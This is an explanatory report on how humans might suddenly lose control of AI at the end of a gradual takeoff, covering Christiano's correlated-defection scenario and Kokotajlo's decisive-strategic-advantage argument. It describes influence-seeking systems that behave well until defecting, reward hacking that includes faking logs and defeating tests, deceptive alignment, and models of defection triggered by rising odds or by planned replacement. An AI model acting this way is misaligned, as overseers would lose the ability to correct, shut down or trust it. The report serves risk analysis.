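# Sudden loss of control at the end of a gradual AI takeoff

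## What takeoff, control and a sudden ending mean

In an AI takeover, AI systems end up making the decisions that matter most for the future, in pursuit of goals that people would reject. For a long time, most writers who took the possibility seriously pictured an abrupt takeover, in which one machine becomes far more intelligent than any human within days or weeks and nobody has time to respond. Many researchers now expect smoother progress, spread over years. A gradual process can still end suddenly, as when a bank weakens for years and then fails in an afternoon, so smoother progress does not by itself imply that humans would lose control slowly or would see the danger and stop it. Researchers disagree about whether AI could follow that pattern, partly because they use the same words for different things.

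Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. A takeoff is gradual if capability never jumps far ahead of what past progress would have led people to expect. Older texts call this a "slow" or "soft" takeoff, though neither word specifies a number of years. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* lists about a dozen competing usages.

### One system that leaves everyone behind

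The gradual view began as a reply to an older view, in which a single AI project, in a world much like today's, produces a system that soon becomes more capable than everyone else combined. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this older view in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had argued for something similar before him.

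Bostrom's reasoning rests on a simple equation, which *Superintelligence 6*, an instalment of an online reading group on the book, sets out:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve further. A machine that reaches human level attracts money and researchers, so optimization power grows. Later, at a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the machine itself does most of the improving. Each improvement then speeds up the next one, and unless recalcitrance rises just as fast, growth explodes. Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely.

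The crossover matters a great deal, and it is further off than it sounds. The commentary in *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster to use. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement comes only 1.0005 times as fast. Feedback that weak takes a very long time to have a significant effect. An AI project would have to supply most of its own inputs before self-improvement dominated, and the commentary finds too little in Bostrom's chapter to show that one project would reach that point before the rest of the world.

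Yudkowsky's version is called "hard takeoff" or "foom". Its central claim is that a single system outgrows the world's ability to control it. The economist Robin Hanson rejected that claim, though he also expected very rapid change. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, he argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double in months, but that no single project would leave all the others behind. So even the early debate was about whether one project would pull far ahead at least as much as how fast change would come.

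Yudkowsky also argues from evolution that a small change in a mind's design can bring an enormous change in what it can do. Humans and chimpanzees have very similar brains, yet only humans build nuclear reactors. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher and the main proponent of the gradual view, replies that evolution did not select for scientific or engineering ability. AI developers do select for usefulness, so they should find weaker but still useful versions first. Yudkowsky answers that the human case still shows that small design changes can cause such large changes in ability, whatever was being selected for. On his account, the economy grows at about its usual rate until the end.

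### How fast "gradual" can be

In 2018 Christiano proposed a test to distinguish slow takeoff from fast. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double, so even a four-year doubling would be far faster than the world economy has grown in modern times. The argument behind the test is that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that will already transform the economy.

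The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* shows that a takeoff can pass the test without being calm. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for human labour, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. With human output held at 1, the figures are as follows.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
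| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little ordinary human growth completes the doubling. Output then doubles again in one year. This takeoff counts as slow under Christiano's test, although AI made up about 1% of the economy only four years before the one-year doubling began. Tripling each year is roughly the fastest AI output can grow for the takeoff to count as slow. If AI output quadrupled each year, the first one-year doubling would begin when total output had grown by only about half, and the takeoff would count as fast.

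A smooth takeoff may even finish sooner than a sudden one, because if weaker systems are useful, they speed up research before stronger ones arrive. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* criticizes the word "slow" for this reason.

Others measure takeoff by what AI can do rather than by output. In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Tom Davidson considers how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. In early 2023 he estimated about three years, with clearly superhuman systems within another year. Bostrom would have called that a moderate takeoff and Christiano's followers would call it slow, but most governments would find it very fast.

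### What it means to lose control

In this report, humans lose control when they permanently lose the ability to correct, redirect or shut down the AI systems that shape their future. A single system that escapes its operators for a week is less serious if people can still contain it.

Control might pass to a single holder, who would need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises this as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete domination of the world. The holder might choose not to use that advantage. Capability alone does not guarantee it either. Grace points out that all the copies of an AI program could together outproduce humanity without anyone having a decisive strategic advantage, because different owners might control different copies.

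Such an advantage also doesn't logically require a jump in capability. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* is an informal wiki table of five authors' views, two of which end with a single dominant project. Yudkowsky's scenario gets there through a sudden jump, but in the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's, capability grows without one. According to the wiki, dominance without a jump looks unstable, since a dominant project could probably produce a jump soon afterwards.

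When control is lost is a separate question, and the answer may not be the date historians would pick. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues that the date to worry about is the point of no return, which he defines as the day people trying to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it much. More generally, it is the moment after which humans can no longer regain control, whether or not anyone notices.

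Kokotajlo's three examples all put that moment before any visible takeover. In one, a superhuman system is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it (make it pursue the goals its makers intend), and rival developers will soon release their own versions. The conquest itself might take years. In another, weaker systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In the third, which needs no generally capable AI, persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that governments can no longer take the problem seriously. He allows that influence may instead decline over several years, and that the decline may already have begun.

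An influence-seeking AI system behaves well as long as good behaviour is its best way to gain or keep influence. Defection is the moment when an AI system stops acting as its operators intend, in order to gain or keep power. An influence-seeking system can behave well right up until it defects, so a gradual takeoff could end suddenly, with humans going from a recoverable position to an unrecoverable one in days or weeks.

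### Seven scenarios

By 2021 seven takeover scenarios dominated the discussion. Christiano had written three of them, the AI researcher Andrew Critch two and Kokotajlo one; the seventh was the single superintelligence of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. A classification from that year separates them by speed (whether capability jumps), by whether one system takes over or many do, and by the kind of misalignment, meaning how the systems' goals go wrong. In outer misalignment, developers train a system on a badly chosen objective, such as reducing *reported* crime, and the system pursues exactly that. In inner misalignment, the system picks up some other goal during training, such as avoiding shutdown, and scores well on the official objective only because doing so serves that goal.

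| Scenario | Capability | Who takes over | Misalignment | When it becomes irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single superintelligence (Bostrom, Yudkowsky) | Sudden jump | One system | Outer or inner | After rapid self-improvement |
| Flash economy (Critch) | Jump over some months | Many | Outer | By about the second year, when AI-run industry can defend itself |
| What failure looks like, part 1 (Christiano) | Gradual | Many | Outer, fairly mild | At no particular moment |
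| Another (outer) alignment failure story (Christiano) | Gradual | Many | Outer, worse | When AI can control what its overseers see |
| Production Web (Critch) | Gradual | Many | Outer, worse still | When humans can no longer stop production that harms them |
| What failure looks like, part 2 (Christiano) | Gradual | Many | Inner | In a crisis, as failures cascade |
| Soft takeoff to decisive advantage (Kokotajlo) | Gradual | One system | Outer or inner | When the leader can defeat all rivals |

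Five of the seven scenarios involve no jump in capability. Four of those five still include a definite moment at which the loss of control becomes irreversible. The exception is the first part of *What failure looks like*.

Slow and fast scenarios rest on different assumptions. If one system becomes unstoppable soon after release, a single bad decision is enough, and there is no need to explain why society failed to react. In a slow scenario, companies and governments go on deploying dangerous systems for years, perhaps after several accidents. This is plausible only under strong competitive pressure, from profits too large to give up or military rivals too close to ignore. But the AI in a slow scenario can be weaker. Systems that have spent years running factories, handling money and flying drones already hold much of what they need, because people gave it to them, while a newly built superintelligence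 would have to seize it all. A war or natural disaster further reduces how capable the AI must be. The reduction is smaller in Kokotajlo's scenario than in the others, since his leading system must defeat other advanced AIs as well as humans.

This finding concerns how the scenarios are built and cannot show which of them is likely, but it does show where to look for evidence. The single-superintelligence scenario depends mostly on a claim about technology, while the slow scenarios depend largely on claims about institutions.

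A survey in August 2020 asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or some comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects) and to estimate how likely each of several routes was. The 75 who replied gave, on average, 16% to a single superintelligence, 16% to influence-seeking systems that fail catastrophically, 18% to a slow loss of influence to AI that pursues easily measured goals, 26% to war and deliberate misuse combined, and 25% to anything else. These figures are rough, because the abbreviated results published at the time put the average for each of the five named routes (counting war and misuse separately) between 15% and 18%, which would bring war and misuse together to at least 30%.

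Respondents also disagreed widely. Every route had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and the median respondent rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Since joining the field, 69% had lowered their estimate for the single superintelligence. These opinions come from a small community more than two years before ChatGPT, and they don't measure how likely a catastrophe is, but they show that by 2020 the older picture had become one possibility among several.

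### Four views of the ending

The second part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes many influence-seeking systems defecting within the same short period, with each failure making the next more likely. Kokotajlo argues that one actor can turn a modest lead into a decisive strategic advantage even while capability grows smoothly. Writers on gradual disempowerment expect humans to lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, without any seizure of power. The most hopeful view is that gradual growth leaves rivals and governments able to resist. Christiano supported this view in a guest contribution to Grace's reading group, observing that new technologies usually spread too widely for a small group to dominate the world with them.

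## The view that many AI systems defect together

Christiano published *What failure looks like* in March 2019 because he thought the usual picture of an AI catastrophe, in which one malicious system takes its creators by surprise, was probably wrong. In the first part of the post, control erodes slowly as society pursues whatever it can measure. The second part starts in the same world, with AI spread through companies, police forces and armies, but people lose control suddenly when the systems defect together.

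Christiano (2023) returned to this ending four years later in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to AI researchers. He describes a world in which AI systems run warehouses, factories and data centres, write most code, make most trades and would fight any war. Very few people understand the most important parts of this economy.

### How training could produce influence-seeking systems

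Developers build modern AI systems with a training process that tries out a huge number of policies (ways of choosing what to do) and keeps adjusting the ones that score well on some objective. If one of these policies understands the world well and aims to gain influence, it will score well too, because people deploy systems that score well and deployment brings influence. Developers therefore cannot tell from the score alone whether a policy is seeking influence or simply doing what they wanted.

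A reader, Erich Grunewald, thought this sounded circular, since training rewards the score, not influence. Christiano replied with the example of a competent policy whose goal is to get paperclips in the very long run. The policy can work out that a good score now will help it get paperclips later, so it gets a good score, and training may select it without anyone ever rewarding the pursuit of influence.

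This establishes that training could select such systems, but Christiano writes that he doesn't know how often it would. He worries because many different goals make influence useful, while the goal that the developers intended is a narrow target. However, training changes policies gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing while it is still too simple to benefit from seeking influence. He doubts that this protection lasts, because if a system becomes sophisticated while its grasp of the intended goal is still imperfect, making it slightly more influence-seeking would raise its score just as well as improving that grasp. He concludes that influence-seeking is "very plausible" by default, and thinks it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

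Other readers were less sure. John Maxwell pointed to an AI system that learned to play a boat-racing game and collected power-ups instead of finishing the race. He asked why it hadn't finished the race to reassure its developers, if systems with the wrong goal tend to hide it. The system knew nothing about its developers, which would explain this, but Maxwell doubted that such knowledge would have changed much. Jan Kulveit suggested that influence-seeking might take more computation than straightforward behaviour, in which case developers could partly suppress it by penalising computation. Both points are about what training does in practice, which Christiano's argument leaves open.

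By 2023 he had two separate routes to the same result. The first is reward hacking, in which a system raises its measured score without doing what people wanted. The less people understand a task, the more they have to judge an AI system by results, and a system can improve its results by corrupting the measurement. Christiano arranges the possibilities by severity:

- flattering the person who gives the rating
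- writing code that defeats the tests meant to check it
- faking the logs that would reveal an error
- replacing the software on a server so that nobody can investigate it remotely
- disempowering humans altogether, so that nobody can ever go back and lower the score

The other route is deceptive alignment, a form of inner misalignment in which the system scores well so that training will not change its aims. Even a reward hacker, which pursues only its score, has a reason to take control if it can.

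### Why good behaviour is weak evidence

Christiano argues that if people respond by giving more responsibility to the systems that seem trustworthy, seeming trustworthy becomes the best strategy for gaining influence. He adds that careless testing can make matters worse, because an influence-seeking system will work hard to beat whatever test people use.

Punishing bad behaviour has a similar weakness. If an AI system wrecks a server and its operators give that episode a low score, the system might learn not to wreck servers. It might instead learn to make sure that no human ever gives it a low score when it does something like that. Either lesson would help it avoid the punishment, and Christiano says it is unclear which one training would instil.

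That leaves monitoring, which he compares to an immune system. A monitor works only while it has some advantage in knowledge or understanding over the system it watches. Once AI systems can outthink humans, the monitors must be AI systems as well. But developers have to train those monitors too, and training can select influence-seeking ones for the same reasons as before.

This is a good argument against assuming that automated monitors are safe, but it doesn't show that they must fail, because a monitor may be good enough even if it is weaker than the system it watches. Christiano makes a similar point in the comments under his post. He says that most plausible ways for an AI system to corrupt its sensors pass through intermediate stages, where a weaker AI could recognise hints of corruption. He expects this defence to break down eventually, but quite late. How late depends on how quickly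 the monitors improve compared with the systems they watch. The research group EleutherAI modelled this "oversight race" in *dynamical models of ai governability*. The team knew of no earlier quantitative treatment and offered its own only as a proof of concept.

### The long useful phase

Influence-seeking systems gain most of their early influence by being useful. They make money for their owners, give sensible policy advice so that more people consult them, and try to make people happy. Anyone looking at the economy in this period would see AI working well.

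Christiano imagines some serious but local failures, such as an automated company that runs off with the money, or a police system that starts seizing resources and resists being shut down. He notes that in a world full of AI systems, one that misbehaves is not generally a problem, because others will oppose it or report it to humans. Most people understand broadly that something could go wrong on a larger scale. But they can't say how large the risk is, and reducing it would be expensive, so they may wait for a clear warning shot that never comes.

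In this view, society comes to rely on AI so much that it could not recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail or defect within the same short period. In early 2023 Christiano thought the world had not yet reached that point. He said people would probably have been all right if every deep-learning system had turned against them at once. He expects this to change even in his optimistic scenarios. In those, AI systems acting together could take over, but people let that situation arise only after making sure the systems would not try.

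It is much less clear where the threshold lies. About a year after the post appeared, the AI researcher Richard Ngo went back to it hoping to quote its examples, but found them too vague to use. They left unclear whether AI must control the armed forces before a failure becomes irrecoverable, or whether control of basic infrastructure would be enough. They also left unclear how well the systems would have to cooperate to stop humans from disabling them one at a time, so Ngo lowered his confidence in the scenario. His complaint seems fair, because without answers to these questions nobody can tell how near the threshold is or measure whether society is moving towards it.

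### How a smooth change can flip behaviour

Once humans can no longer count on defeating an attempt to seize power, an influence-seeking AI system may do better in a catastrophe than under existing institutions.

A small calculation shows why the resulting change in behaviour can be abrupt. Let C be the value to a system of continuing to comply, S the value of a successful defection, F the value of a failed one, and p the probability that a defection succeeds. On average, defecting is worth pS + (1 − p)F. The system complies while C is larger than this, so it switches when p passes

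p* = (C − F) ÷ (S − F)

With made-up values of 10 for complying, 0 for failure and 100 for success, p* = 10 ÷ 100 = 0.1.

| Probability of success | Value of complying | Expected value of defecting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 5 | Complies |
| 0.07 | 10 | 7 | Complies |
| 0.09 | 10 | 9 | Complies |
| 0.11 | 10 | 11 | Defects |
| 0.13 | 10 | 13 | Defects |
| 0.15 | 10 | 15 | Defects |

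The probability rises in equal steps, but the system's behaviour changes only once. Operators who watched only its behaviour would see no difference between the first and third rows, although by the third row the system is close to defecting.

A system that expects its operators to replace it has less to gain from complying. If it sees a 50% chance of being replaced and left with nothing, complying is worth only 5 on average, and p* falls to 0.05. At a success probability of 0.07, it would then defect, whereas it would have complied if it had expected to stay in place. News of a planned replacement could therefore lead a system to defect even if its power had not grown.

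In the comments, Ngo objected that the AI systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another and make catastrophes less likely. In the illustration, raising the value of complying from 10 to 60 raises p* to 0.6. Lowering the value of failure from 0 to −90 instead raises p* to about 0.53. Wei Dai, another commenter, answered that AI systems might expect humans to coordinate eventually and take back the systems' influence, which would make complying worth less. The systems might also expect to seize many human-owned resources in a catastrophe, or expect frightened humans to hand them more power to deal with it. Both sides can accept the formula while disagreeing about the values that go into it, which nobody has measured.

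The calculation also assumes that the system has stable aims, weighs expected values and judges its chances correctly. A system that overestimated its chances would defect too early and probably fail. More importantly, the calculation covers only one system. If a thousand systems had thresholds scattered between 0.1 and 0.9, a slow rise in p would produce a long series of separate defections, so a sudden loss of control would require something that made many of them defect at about the same time.

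### The trigger and the cascade

Christiano expects the catastrophe to begin during a crisis, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. As society comes to depend on AI, its ability to recover from a large failure falls slowly, and it drops further for a while whenever something else goes wrong. Recovery is therefore likely to first become impossible during one of these temporary drops. In the illustration, p might be a safe 0.08 in peacetime and jump to 0.12 when war breaks out. Christiano adds in his talk that a war also makes it harder for people to notice odd behaviour and intervene.

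The crisis also causes the first local failures, as a few automated systems go wrong in response to the shock and make the disturbance larger. Other systems then face conditions less and less like their training, and they start to fail too. People make things worse as they panic and as the incentives that normally keep them at their jobs break down. Christiano finds it hard to see how unaided humans could withstand this without a large, deliberate effort beforehand to rely less on brittle machines, which might itself be very expensive.

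In the 2023 version, the cascade also depends on what the systems expect. Some judge that a takeover will probably succeed and begin to act on that judgment. As the world becomes stranger and human control looks weaker, more systems conclude that it is time to act.

As an illustration, suppose that ten systems will each defect once the chance of success reaches a threshold, and that the thresholds are 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and so on up to 0.28. The chance starts at 0.10, so the first system defects. If each defection raises the chance for the others by 0.03, the first raises it to 0.13 and the second system defects. That raises it to 0.16, the third defects, and the rest soon follow. If each defection adds only 0.01, the chance stops at 0.11 and the second system does not defect. Whether the systems suddenly defect together therefore depends on how much each defection improves the others' chances,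 which in turn depends on how separate systems would coordinate.

According to Christiano, such a defection would differ from a normal accident or war mainly because powerful influence-seeking systems would remain afterwards, and they would be too sophisticated for humans to get rid of. He adds that it might be hard to tell apart from an ordinary conflict at the time, since many humans would probably sympathise with the AI systems.

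He also describes a version without any visible catastrophe. As police forces, government offices and armies automate, human control comes to depend on a complicated system. One day military leaders give an order and nothing happens. They panic, but any response has to pass through the same system and fails in the same way. There may be no violence. The leaders discover suddenly that they have lost control, though the loss may have been gradual and may have happened some time earlier. Influence-seeking systems could also reach the same position legally, or through manipulation and deception.

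### Breakdown or revolt

Readers have understood this scenario in two ways, and the original wording supports both. Phrases such as "automation failure" and "brittle machines" suggest a breakdown, like a power cut spreading across a continent. The passage on changed incentives suggests a revolt, in which AI systems turn against humans because they now expect to win.

Even if the scenario starts as a breakdown, some of the AI systems must actively resist afterwards for humans to lose control permanently, since societies have rebuilt after terrible disasters. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking AI systems with contamination from a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread or to stop the cleanup, whereas power-seeking systems would try to defeat the people working to contain them.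 If AI systems merely malfunction, he argues, it is much harder to see why humans would not notice the problem and correct it before it became an existential one.

Carl Shulman, a researcher, complained in a 2019 comment under the post that its language misled readers into believing that no robot armies would seize the world. He argued that every army worth anything would be robotic by that stage, so humans in a conflict with AI would face military force they could not overcome even if they united. As evidence, he cited an article on the news site Vox, which took "influence" to mean influence over people and described the result as a societal breakdown that left humans taking advice from persuasive machines.

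Christiano agreed with much of this. He said that control of the military was a central example of what he meant by influence, that robot armies were important to the second part, and that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. But he stood by the image of the ignored order and did not want to emphasize the armies. He thought humans would probably lose soon after losing became possible, well before a robot army could beat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to win than a clean war. He also thought that stressing the final battle might lead people to believe that unity and stability would solve the problem, when they would only delay it.

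The revolt reading has since become more explicit. In the same comment thread, Kokotajlo matched the scenario to Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI system prepares in secret, behaves well until it is strong enough and then takes over. Zack Davis later called the scenario the same turn happening piecemeal, in many systems across society. By 2023 Christiano was comparing the dynamics to a human revolt or coup. Each AI system has good reason to stay loyal while it expects the others to do so, but this deterrent disappears once each expects the others to join in. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures*, an essay on the likely results of training powerful AI with human feedback, similarly describes an AI takeover as a possibly violent uprising or coup.

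The two readings, a breakdown and a revolt, call for different precautions. Manual backups and spare capacity would help against a breakdown, because a malfunctioning power station would not try to stop engineers from bypassing it. In a revolt, the AI systems would know about the backups and could disable them first. The readings also need different evidence. A breakdown requires only that automated systems depend on one another and fail in unfamiliar conditions, as complicated machinery often does, while a revolt requires AI systems that keep hidden aims over long periods and can tell when defecting would serve those aims.

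### How much is argument and how much assumption

Christiano gives reasons for most of the early steps. He argues that a system can score well and still seek influence, that tests can reward the appearance of good behaviour, and that automated monitors face the same pressure as everything else. If a system does seek influence, the change in incentives also follows fairly directly. The later steps rest more on assumption. He supposes that companies and governments will hand over critical functions without keeping a way to manage on their own, and that enough of the most capable systems will share the same flaw. In the talk he states the second assumption conditionally, saying that people are in trouble if all the smartest systems have the same problem. He describes how the cascade might happen but supports it with no model or historical case.

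Carlsmith divides a broader version of the argument into six premises, and the fourth and fifth correspond closely to this gap. The fourth is that deployed AI systems will seek power in ways that do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total. The fifth is that this will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered. Someone could accept the fourth premise and reject the fifth, expecting very damaging failures that people still contain. In April 2021 Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises hold by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he put it above 10%. His figures cover both sudden and gradual takeovers, so the probability of this ending would be lower.

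Christiano wrote that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely, and that he was describing what happens if people fail to make AI systems try to do what their makers intend. In the comments he said his median expectation was that people would solve this problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. In 2023 he put the probability of outcomes like those in his talk at "tens of percent" and called his conclusions somewhat speculative.

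*Catastrophe through Chaos*, a personal post from January 2025 by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, says its author used to expect something like Christiano's story, but with AI systems scheming against their developers much earlier. The author had increasingly come to expect a more chaotic kind of failure.

Christiano also thought that experiments could do much to settle the matter. He told his audience that if reward hacking and deceptive alignment are real problems, researchers will probably see clear evidence of them in the laboratory first. He expected people to need some imagination to see how a model misbehaving on a test server could lead to the loss of a country, and he was not confident that milder evidence would make developers stop.

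## The view that one actor pulls decisively ahead

A single AI project might get far enough ahead to defeat everyone else combined, even if no AI's capabilities ever jump suddenly. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that this could happen. This kind of takeover doesn't require anything to make many AI systems defect at about the same time.

Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's description of the future as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. People often cited Christiano when they argued that no project could dominate such a world, because rivals would always be close behind and would unite against the leader. Kokotajlo disagreed, giving a 30% or higher chance that a single project, or a single AI, would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage if it chose to. He didn't expect a human group to conquer the world, but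 he worried that a misaligned AI inside the leading project might. A project that had aligned its AI might instead use its lead to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects.

The lead in this scenario grows gradually, but the chance of winning a conflict can go from poor to near certain along the way. Kokotajlo compares military strength using Elo ratings, which chess players use to rank one another. With an advantage of d points, the chance of winning is

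1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

An Elo advantage of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning, 400 points gives 91%, and 800 points gives 99%. A steadily growing lead could therefore raise an AI system's chance of winning past the threshold at which it defects.

### What a 30-year lead was worth

Kokotajlo claims that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. He imagines all of 1939 Germany being moved to the world of 1910, and guesses that it would have had an advantage of about 400 points over everyone else combined.

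His evidence is mostly military. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and newer ships made those steamships obsolete about a decade later. In a dogfight between planes built 30 years apart, the newer ones could keep winning until they ran out of ammunition. Small, technologically advanced countries repeatedly beat much larger empires. In 1910 any of the great powers could have taken Africa, Asia and South America if the others had not stood in the way.

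He concludes that a great power 30 years ahead of all the others could have taken over the world. None ever got that far ahead, because several countries stayed near the front and kept one another in check. Thirty years of progress takes 3 years at 10 times the speed, and just under four months at 100 times the speed. He thinks leads of these lengths would be enough to take over the world in a gradual AI takeoff.

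Kokotajlo says he is not a historian, and readers of the post found weak points. One argued that the Germany of 1939 relied on foreign trade and on fuel that the world of 1910 could not have supplied, so its tanks would have stopped. Kokotajlo first replied that Germany could have seized western Europe's industry in time, but later said the reader might be right.

Another reader objected that the 30-year figure comes from the largest countries, which already made up a good part of the world. An AI project that spends $1 billion a year is about 1/100,000 of the world economy, and would have to double about 17 times to equal it. Kokotajlo answered with the example of Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico with a tiny fraction of the region's people and wealth and ruled it three years later. The example shows that a small force can win, but if so, a lead measured in years is a poor guide to who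 will win.

### How a project could stay ahead

Many people found it implausible that one project could pull ahead of everyone, because they thought it would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answers with a toy model in which each project makes discoveries and decides whether to publish or hoard them. Each project can use its own discoveries and everything others have published.

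Suppose nine projects each make 10 discoveries a year and publish them all, while a tenth makes 12 and keeps them secret. After a year, each of the nine can use 90 discoveries and the tenth can use 102. The tenth is ahead of every other project even though it has produced far less than the other nine combined, and its lead grows by 12 discoveries each year. If having more discoveries also speeds up research, the lead grows even faster.

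Rivals can learn secrets through leaks, spies, and products they can copy. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, and still needed four more years to build its own. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only slightly while research sped up 10 to 100 times, because people would still be working in companies and governments much like today's. He was not very confident in this forecast, and noted that AI could make spying either easier or harder.

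A project that sells nothing also needs funding. Kokotajlo thought investors, a parent company or a government could support a leading project for about five years. He pointed out that, as of 2019, DeepMind had never made a profit and was costing its parent company about $1 billion a year. He also argued that one AI project leaks far less than a whole economy. England had tried to hoard its early industrial technology, he noted, but spies and entrepreneurs took the blueprints and expertise abroad.

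In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff, hiding their own research while still using public research. The front-runner starts a year ahead, but leaks and sales cut its lead to six months. Kokotajlo equates this with a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era, but if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months is equivalent to only 5 to 50 years. It would match the 30 years he needs only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

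### Whether the others could combine

Kokotajlo raised the coalition objection himself. If one project kept all its secrets, the others could unite and cut it off from the technology they share with each other. Even without a coalition, secrecy would put the project at a milder disadvantage, because refusing to sell its technology would leave it with less money for research.

He replied that a coalition to share AI research is harder to form than a trade embargo, because he thought AI progress depends largely on a few exceptional people talking face to face. He also replied that a successful coalition is just another project, so one project would still hold a decisive strategic advantage. This second reply holds partly by definition. If a broad alliance of countries held the strongest AI, the outcome would be very different from one in which a single company or AI system held it.

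Christiano disputed the first reply in the comments. He thought AI progress came mostly from computing power, energy, data and other software, so a coalition would look much like the existing world economy, whose members already sell technology to one another. Kokotajlo answered that a coalition that wide could not keep its secrets from the leader, while the leader could keep its secrets from the coalition. He expected projects to form two or three alliances of almost equal strength. That may well be realistic, but alliances so evenly matched would leave no single one dominant.

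Christiano's point about money was harder to answer. A company that sells its technology can spend the proceeds on more research, so a company that hoards its technology should fall behind. Very fast growth adds to the hoarder's disadvantage, because investors who could fund the leading project one year would be relatively poor the next unless they had profited from the boom. Kokotajlo came to accept much of this, but suggested that a government could tax the booming economy and spend the money on a secret project, whose budget would then grow as fast as the economy. The argument that one actor could pull decisively ahead is therefore stronger for a state, or a company backed by one, than for a company on its own.

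### Two measures of a lead

In early 2021 Kokotajlo withdrew the argument. He explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage) that he had confused an ideas lead with a clock-time lead. An ideas lead is the number of discoveries the leader has that the second-placed project lacks, while a clock-time lead is how long the second-placed project needs to reach the leader's current position. As far as he could tell, none of the many readers who had attacked this step had noticed the mistake.

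Some invented numbers show how much it matters. Suppose the world makes 100 discoveries a year, nearly all of them public, and that a 30-year lead, which is 3,000 discoveries at that pace, is enough for dominance. The table shows a project that is 100 discoveries ahead as the pace increases.

| World discoveries per year | Clock-time lead needed | Ideas lead needed | Clock-time lead of a project 100 discoveries ahead |
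|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 years | 3,000 | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 3 years | 3,000 | About 5 weeks |
| 10,000 | 0.3 years | 3,000 | About 4 days |

As Kokotajlo had said, the lead needed for dominance falls from 30 years to less than four months. But the leader's actual lead, measured in clock time, shrinks just as fast, so at every speed it is one thirtieth of the lead required. When most progress is public, keeping a 3-year lead through a takeoff is almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead would have been in the twentieth century. Kokotajlo had assumed that a project with a lead of a year or so could keep it while the requirement fell to that level.

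The result is very different if every project relies only on its own discoveries. Suppose each project's stock of discoveries doubles every year, and the leader has 200 while the second-placed project has 100, so the leader is one year ahead. Five years later they have 6,400 and 3,200. The second-placed project is still one year behind, but the leader's advantage has grown from 100 discoveries to 3,200, which is more than the 3,000 needed for dominance. The original argument works in this case because the lead in time stays fixed while the lead in time needed for dominance shrinks.

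Kokotajlo compares this case to two identical cars speeding up on a ramp to a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the time gap stays at three seconds. Public research is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, making them go much faster without adding to the distance between them, so the second car reaches the first one's position sooner.

### The share of progress that is the leader's own

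Which case applies depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own secret discoveries. Kokotajlo gives the example of a leader that makes 10% of its new discoveries in-house and gets 90% from public sources. Suppose it is 100 discoveries ahead by the time it is gaining 1,000 a year, and the second-placed project makes none of its own. After a year the leader has gained 1,000 discoveries and the other project 900, so the lead has doubled to 200. But the second-placed project now gains 200 discoveries in under three months, whereas it once needed a year to gain 100.

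The same reasoning gives a rough minimum for how long dominance would take. If the leader gains N discoveries a year and makes a share s of them itself, its lead can grow by at most s × N a year. Building a lead of 3,000 discoveries from nothing would therefore take at least 3,000 ÷ (s × N) years.

| Leader's own share of its progress | Minimum time at 1,000 discoveries a year | Minimum time at 10,000 discoveries a year |
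|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 years | 3 years |
| 30% | 10 years | 1 year |
| 90% | 3.3 years | 4 months |

These times assume that nothing leaks and that no rival makes the same discovery independently, so real leads would take longer to build.

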